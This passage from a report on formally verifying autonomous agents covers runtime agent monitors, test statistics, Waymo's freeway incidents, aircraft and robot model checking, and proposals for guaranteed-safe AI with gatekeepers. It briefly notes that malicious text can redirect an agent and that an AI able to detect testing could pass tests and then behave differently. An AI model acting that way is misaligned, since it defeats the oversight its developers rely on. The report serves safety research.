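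An agent's behaviour can also change after the recordings are made. A new version of the language model, a reworded instruction or a malicious text the agent encounters may lead to actions unlike any in the data. ProbGuard's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, but ProbGuard doesn't update its Markov chain after deployment. AgentGuard keeps updating its model, but it has to observe new behaviour before the model can reflect it.

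Even for familiar behaviour, 30 recorded runs per task are few. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household models would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model's probability is within 0.1 of the true one. That guarantee also assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant. An error of 0.1 is large for a dangerous event, since the true risk could be 12% when the estimate is 2%.

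### Cheaper proofs and the cost of environment models

Proofs about program code have become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, according to РБК-Украина's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the code would not crash under stated conditions. It also repaired some of the bugs it found. For comparison, Anthropic's article *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* mentions that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. The seL4 proof covers far more than the absence of crashes, so the reduction in effort is smaller than this comparison suggests, but few projects previously had the resources to produce proofs for 123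 libraries.

These proofs can be accepted without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the language model has to try again. The checker does not protect against errors in the specification or the environment model. Anthropic's proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a modelled Linux environment, and a proof checker cannot check whether real Linux behaves like the model.

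Language models seem to have reduced the work of writing environment models. For 93% of the PlanBench plans, GPT-5 produced a model that NuSMV could read. Zuzuárregui and Carpin moved their system from an orchard to vegetable fields by adding four actions, a map of the field, a table of compass directions and three lines about the seeding attachment. He et al. spent a few hours on each set of rules, mostly reading the policy and correcting the language model's output. By contrast, the 1997 model of the Remote Agent executive took about 12 person-weeks, although it described a complicated program in much more detail.

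None of these projects measured whether it now takes less work to check that an environment model matches reality. Checking often requires observing the machine, and having a language model write the code does not reduce that work. If a household robot needs ten minutes per task, 530 runs take 88 hours and 100,000 runs take almost two years of continuous operation. A simulator can produce the runs much faster, but the simulator is then the environment model, and somebody still has to compare it with a real kitchen.

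## What a result about a model says about the physical world

Comparing the simulated kitchen with a real one requires tests. Tests and model checking tend to miss different errors. Suppose that Dennis's agent, which has a stop rule and a follow rule, encounters an obstacle and a path together once in a million decisions. The model checker reaches that case immediately because it is one of only four combinations of obstacle and path. Random testing needs about three million decisions to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. But if the robot's wheels slip on wet floors, testing will reveal the problem the first time the floor is wet, while model checking will miss it if the model has no wet floors.

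### What a clean test record shows

If a robot fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, the probability that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the true failure rate p is 3/n, the probability of n trials without a failure is about e^(−3), or 5%. If the rate were higher, that result would be even less likely. After n trials without a failure, statisticians therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

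| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The first row applies to the wheeled robot that planned with a model checker, which made 45 runs out of a dead end without a collision. The upper bound on its collision rate is 6.7%. The reactive robot collided at that same rate, three times in 45 runs, so these runs alone do not show that the planning robot is safer. The last row applies to the aircraft limit mentioned earlier, one catastrophic fault in a billion flying hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to reach three billion hours. A single failure in that time would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

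The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Three hundred drives down one corridor are weak evidence about other corridors. Three hundred repeats of a simulation with no randomness count as one trial, because they all give the same result. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero when the software changes, unless the engineers can argue that the change does not affect the failures they are counting.

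Model checking has no comparable formula. A proof about a model that is an over-approximation covers even an event that happens once in a billion hours, but if the model leaves something out, the proof can't be used to estimate how often the omission will matter.

### Waymo on streets and freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo has a far longer physical record than any of the robots described so far. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of these miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on about 182 crashes, so chance could have shifted it by only about 15% in either direction.

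Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the human figure includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. However, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, gives a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles. Even if there had been no fatal crash in the 271 million miles, the 3/n rule would only put the rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

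The comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo's robotaxis started using California's freeways in November 2025 and that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July.

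In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

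The good crash record is compatible with the ban because the crash rates come from different roads and count only injuries. A car that drives into a closure and out again without hitting anyone does not affect them. To show by testing alone that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake, and those closures would have to be as varied as the ones on real freeways.

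Model checking the cars' decisions might not have helped. CBS News reports that the June recall followed cases in which the software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. A proof that the car never enters a closure it has recognised could have been correct without covering those cases.

### An unmanned aircraft in a model and a flight simulator

Simulation lies between an exhaustive check and a physical test. It can run the real software in a detailed simulated world, but each simulation covers only one possible run. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, applies both AJPF and a flight simulator to the same BDI agent, a more developed version of the unmanned aircraft program described earlier.

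They wrote 23 properties, based on the British Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does. Three of the rules, all about avoiding collisions, share one formula:

□(**B** intruder → ◇**B** emergency_avoid)

The formula means that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has entered its avoidance phase. One of the three rules requires a pilot to turn right, but the formula does not include a turn. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner will steer the aircraft to the right and that the flight controls will follow the route.

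Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of anything else. With random percepts, AJPF could check that the agent reacts to a warning about distance, but could not check the distance itself. The researchers therefore wrote a Java model with positions, headings and speeds. In this model, an intruder approaches head-on, and the sensor detects it at 20,000 feet. The aircraft turns right by about 10.6° and turns back once the intruder is out of range.

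With a fixed sensor range, the model has only one run, so checking it is much like testing it. Webster and colleagues then let the range take any value from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps. AJPF proved that the aircraft obeys the 500-foot rule for all 1,001 ranges, with the intruder on the same path each time.

When they compared the model with the flight simulator, the aircraft came much closer together in the simulator.

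| Version, with a sensor range of 20,000 feet | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Java model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Java model with gradual turns | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The error was in the Java model, where the aircraft changed heading instantly. In the flight simulator it turned at 0.83° per second, so the turn took about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the Java model removed 200 feet of the 309-foot difference. Webster and colleagues suggest that part of the rest may come from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which their model still omits. They ran AJPF again on the corrected model, and the 500-foot rule still held for every sensor range.

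Comparing only the verdicts would not have revealed the error, because all three distances are above 500 feet. The error was also in the dangerous direction, since the simplified aircraft dodged better than the detailed one. The first model was therefore not an over-approximation, and a proof of a 1,000-foot rule at this sensor range would not have held for the simulator.

Results from the corrected model also call for caution. Its turn rate came from the flight simulator, so it was bound to agree better with the simulator afterwards. The comparison used only the longest sensor range. With a shorter range, the aircraft would detect the intruder later and have less time to move aside. The aircraft was a virtual prototype, so nobody compared either version of the model with a real flight.

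The model checker AJPF also found an error that had not appeared in the simulated flights because the aircraft always started with plenty of fuel. One property required the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. Otherwise it could hold beliefs about an old and a new fuel level at the same time and approve a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. AJPF reported a violation in under six minutes. The program received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted the belief at only two of them. After the repair, AJPF took almost two hours to cover all 365 states and found no violation.

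Webster and colleagues point out that adding detail to a model can reduce what the checker covers. If the sensor reports only whether an aircraft is approaching, two cases cover every possible report. In a model with explicit flight paths, there may be no path on which an aircraft approaches head-on, and then the checker never runs the agent's avoidance plan. They recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

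### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) added physical experiments in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out, and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, pulling on it and touching it.

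| Method | What runs | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with PRISM | About 300 lines describing the robot, its sensors and the person | Every run of the model |
| Simulation | The robot's real code with a simulated person | A sample |
| Experiment | The real robot with real people | Far fewer |

If two methods disagree, Webster and colleagues check whether a model fails to match reality or the other models, whether somebody translated a requirement wrongly, and whether a tool has a bug or a rounding error. They first compared the success rate of handovers, because a yes-or-no answer can hide differences that numbers reveal. A factory robot had to succeed at least 95% of the time and a research prototype at least 60%. The methods disagreed at first, and the researchers refined the models until all three methods agreed.

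Their description of the PRISM model shows how easily such a disagreement can arise. They had no measurements of the sensors, so they assumed each is right 95% of the time. They also assumed the person is always attentive and ready. If the robot read each sensor once and the errors were independent, the handover would succeed with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, which is high enough for the prototype but not for the factory.

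In the printed code, however, the robot keeps checking its sensors instead of giving up after one bad reading. A second independent set of readings would raise the probability of success to 1 − 0.143² = 0.98, which is enough for the factory. But if the errors persist, as camera errors often do, the success rate may stay near 86%. The only way to find out which calculation applies is to observe the real sensors.

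A requirement can also change its meaning when it is translated into a formula. One requirement is that the robot hands over the object if the human is ready, but the PRISM formula requires this only if the robot has *concluded* from its sensors that the human is ready. If the sensors misread a person who is ready, the robot doesn't hand over the object and the formula still holds. An observer in the laboratory applying the written requirement would count this as a failure. The error would be in the formula, even if the model and the simulator were both accurate.

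Agreement that researchers reach by revising their models is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt. A model whose sensor accuracy comes from ten recorded handovers will reproduce those ten, so a fair test needs new handovers. Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. Webster and colleagues concentrated on a person who knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed, so agreement on the success rate is little evidence of how often handovers would succeed with someone who doesn't know the robot or is distracted.

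### Checking recorded runs against the model

A difference in closest approach shows that something is wrong but not where. Conformance testing compares a recorded run with the model step by step, and asks whether the model allows it. Let s₀, s₁, …, s_k be the recorded states of the machine and α the abstraction function that maps each of them to a state of the model. The recording conforms to the model if

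α(s₀) is a starting state, and the model has a step from α(s_i) to α(s_(i+1)) for every i from 0 to k − 1.

In the flight simulator, the aircraft's heading changes by less than a degree in the first second of its turn. The Java model makes turns instant, so it has no such step, and the comparison would fail at that moment and show that the turn was the cause. No crash is needed to find such an error. The same test would have revealed that the platoon model left out failed lane changes, or that the wheeled robot veered to the right although its safety proof assumed no sideways drift.

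Measurements of continuous quantities never match a model exactly, so engineers allow a tolerance, ε, and the proof needs a margin at least that large. Suppose two aircraft in the model stay at least 929 feet apart, and the real distance is never more than ε below the modelled distance. The real aircraft then stay at least 929 − ε feet apart, so they meet the 500-foot rule if ε is at most 429 feet. The 109-foot difference found with the flight simulator is well within this margin.

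A model that allows every possible step passes every conformance test but is useless for proving safety. Engineers therefore have to make the model loose enough to allow the recorded behaviour and tight enough to prove safety. Probabilistic models need a different test, because a single recorded run cannot contradict a model that gives it a positive probability. Engineers have to compare the model's probabilities with frequencies over many runs.

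If 300 independent runs in a conformance test all fit the model, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of runs in those conditions do not. If a checker has also proved that no collision can occur in the model, then with the same confidence at most about 1% of real runs in those conditions end in a collision. Observing 300 runs without a collision would have shown the same thing without a model, but the conformance result also applies to every other safety property that the checker proves about the model, including properties that nobody had thought of when the tests took place.

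Engineers can continue the comparison after the machine enters service. The cruise control monitor checked one assumption about the environment in this way, by reporting when a driver accelerated in unsafe conditions.

### Proofs for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of verification to advanced AI systems. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

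- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*.

The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or a reliable upper bound on its probability. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, over-approximating them where feasible, but it can leave out the rest. It therefore has the same role as the environment models in the rest of this report.

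The best argument for the proposal is the weakness of testing. The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble later use, but an AI system that can detect when it is being tested could pass any number of tests and behave differently afterwards, and an attacker will look for inputs that the testers did not try. A proof that covers all inputs would deal with both problems.

Critics reply that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. One suggested application is a DNA synthesis machine that produces a sequence only with a proof that the risk of harm is below some limit. For a new virus, such a proof seems to require predicting what the virus does inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a single bacterium's life, and that bacterium had a deliberately minimal set of genes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a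 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Supporters answer that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever system they are given. The DNA machine, for example, could be built to produce only sequences from an approved list. A model of its electronics and chemistry would then be enough, and engineers already have good models of both. This is a strong reply, but "the machine produces only approved sequences" is a much weaker statement than "the machine causes no harm". Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and somebody might combine two harmless sequences into a dangerous one. Engineers who verify a robot's decisions instead of their effects also get an easier proof of a weaker claim.

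The reply works less well for AI systems that act mainly through people, such as one that answers questions, because over-approximation does not help much there. If the world model allows readers to react in any way, it contains runs in which someone reads a harmless recipe and then does serious harm, so the verifier would have to reject every answer. To exclude such runs, the modellers would need a reliable theory of how people react, which nobody has. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for the robot that cannot pass anyone in a corridor because its model lets people move in any way.

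An attacker, unlike bad weather, looks for the gaps in a model. A program correctly proved never to output a password can still reveal the password through its response time if the model does not include time. Incomplete models are most dangerous where there are attackers, which is also where proofs are most attractive.

Critics also object that a proof describes a design, and someone must establish that the actual machine matches it. That may require inspecting the machine's hardware and software, and a person who uses an AI system over the internet can inspect neither.

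Supporters of the proposal expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, while critics expected modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck. The supporters were right about proofs, as the 123 verified libraries show. Language models now also write small environment models quickly, but there has been no comparable advance in predicting the effects of a new virus or of a message read by millions of people. The proposal therefore looks sound for machines whose effects engineers can already predict, such as a drone over a fenced field, but the critics have the better argument so far about general-purpose AI systems.

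### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was its first director. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

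Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

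ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and moved the emphasis to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The first-round projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their planned end. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme.

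ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA does not cite difficulty in modelling the physical world, but its main demonstrations will now be in a field where the environment model can be comparatively small. Ammann's precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That result concerned the security of the software, not how well the helicopter flew.

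The revised plan incorporates some of the critics' points. It lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question. It also predicts that, as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that help people audit them. Other planned tools would check during operation whether new observations still fit the model of the environment, a continuous form of conformance testing.

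Physical systems remain a later goal. One design in the plan combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, whose combined behaviour would be certified, much as the inspection robot's safety agent makes up for an unverified route planner. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
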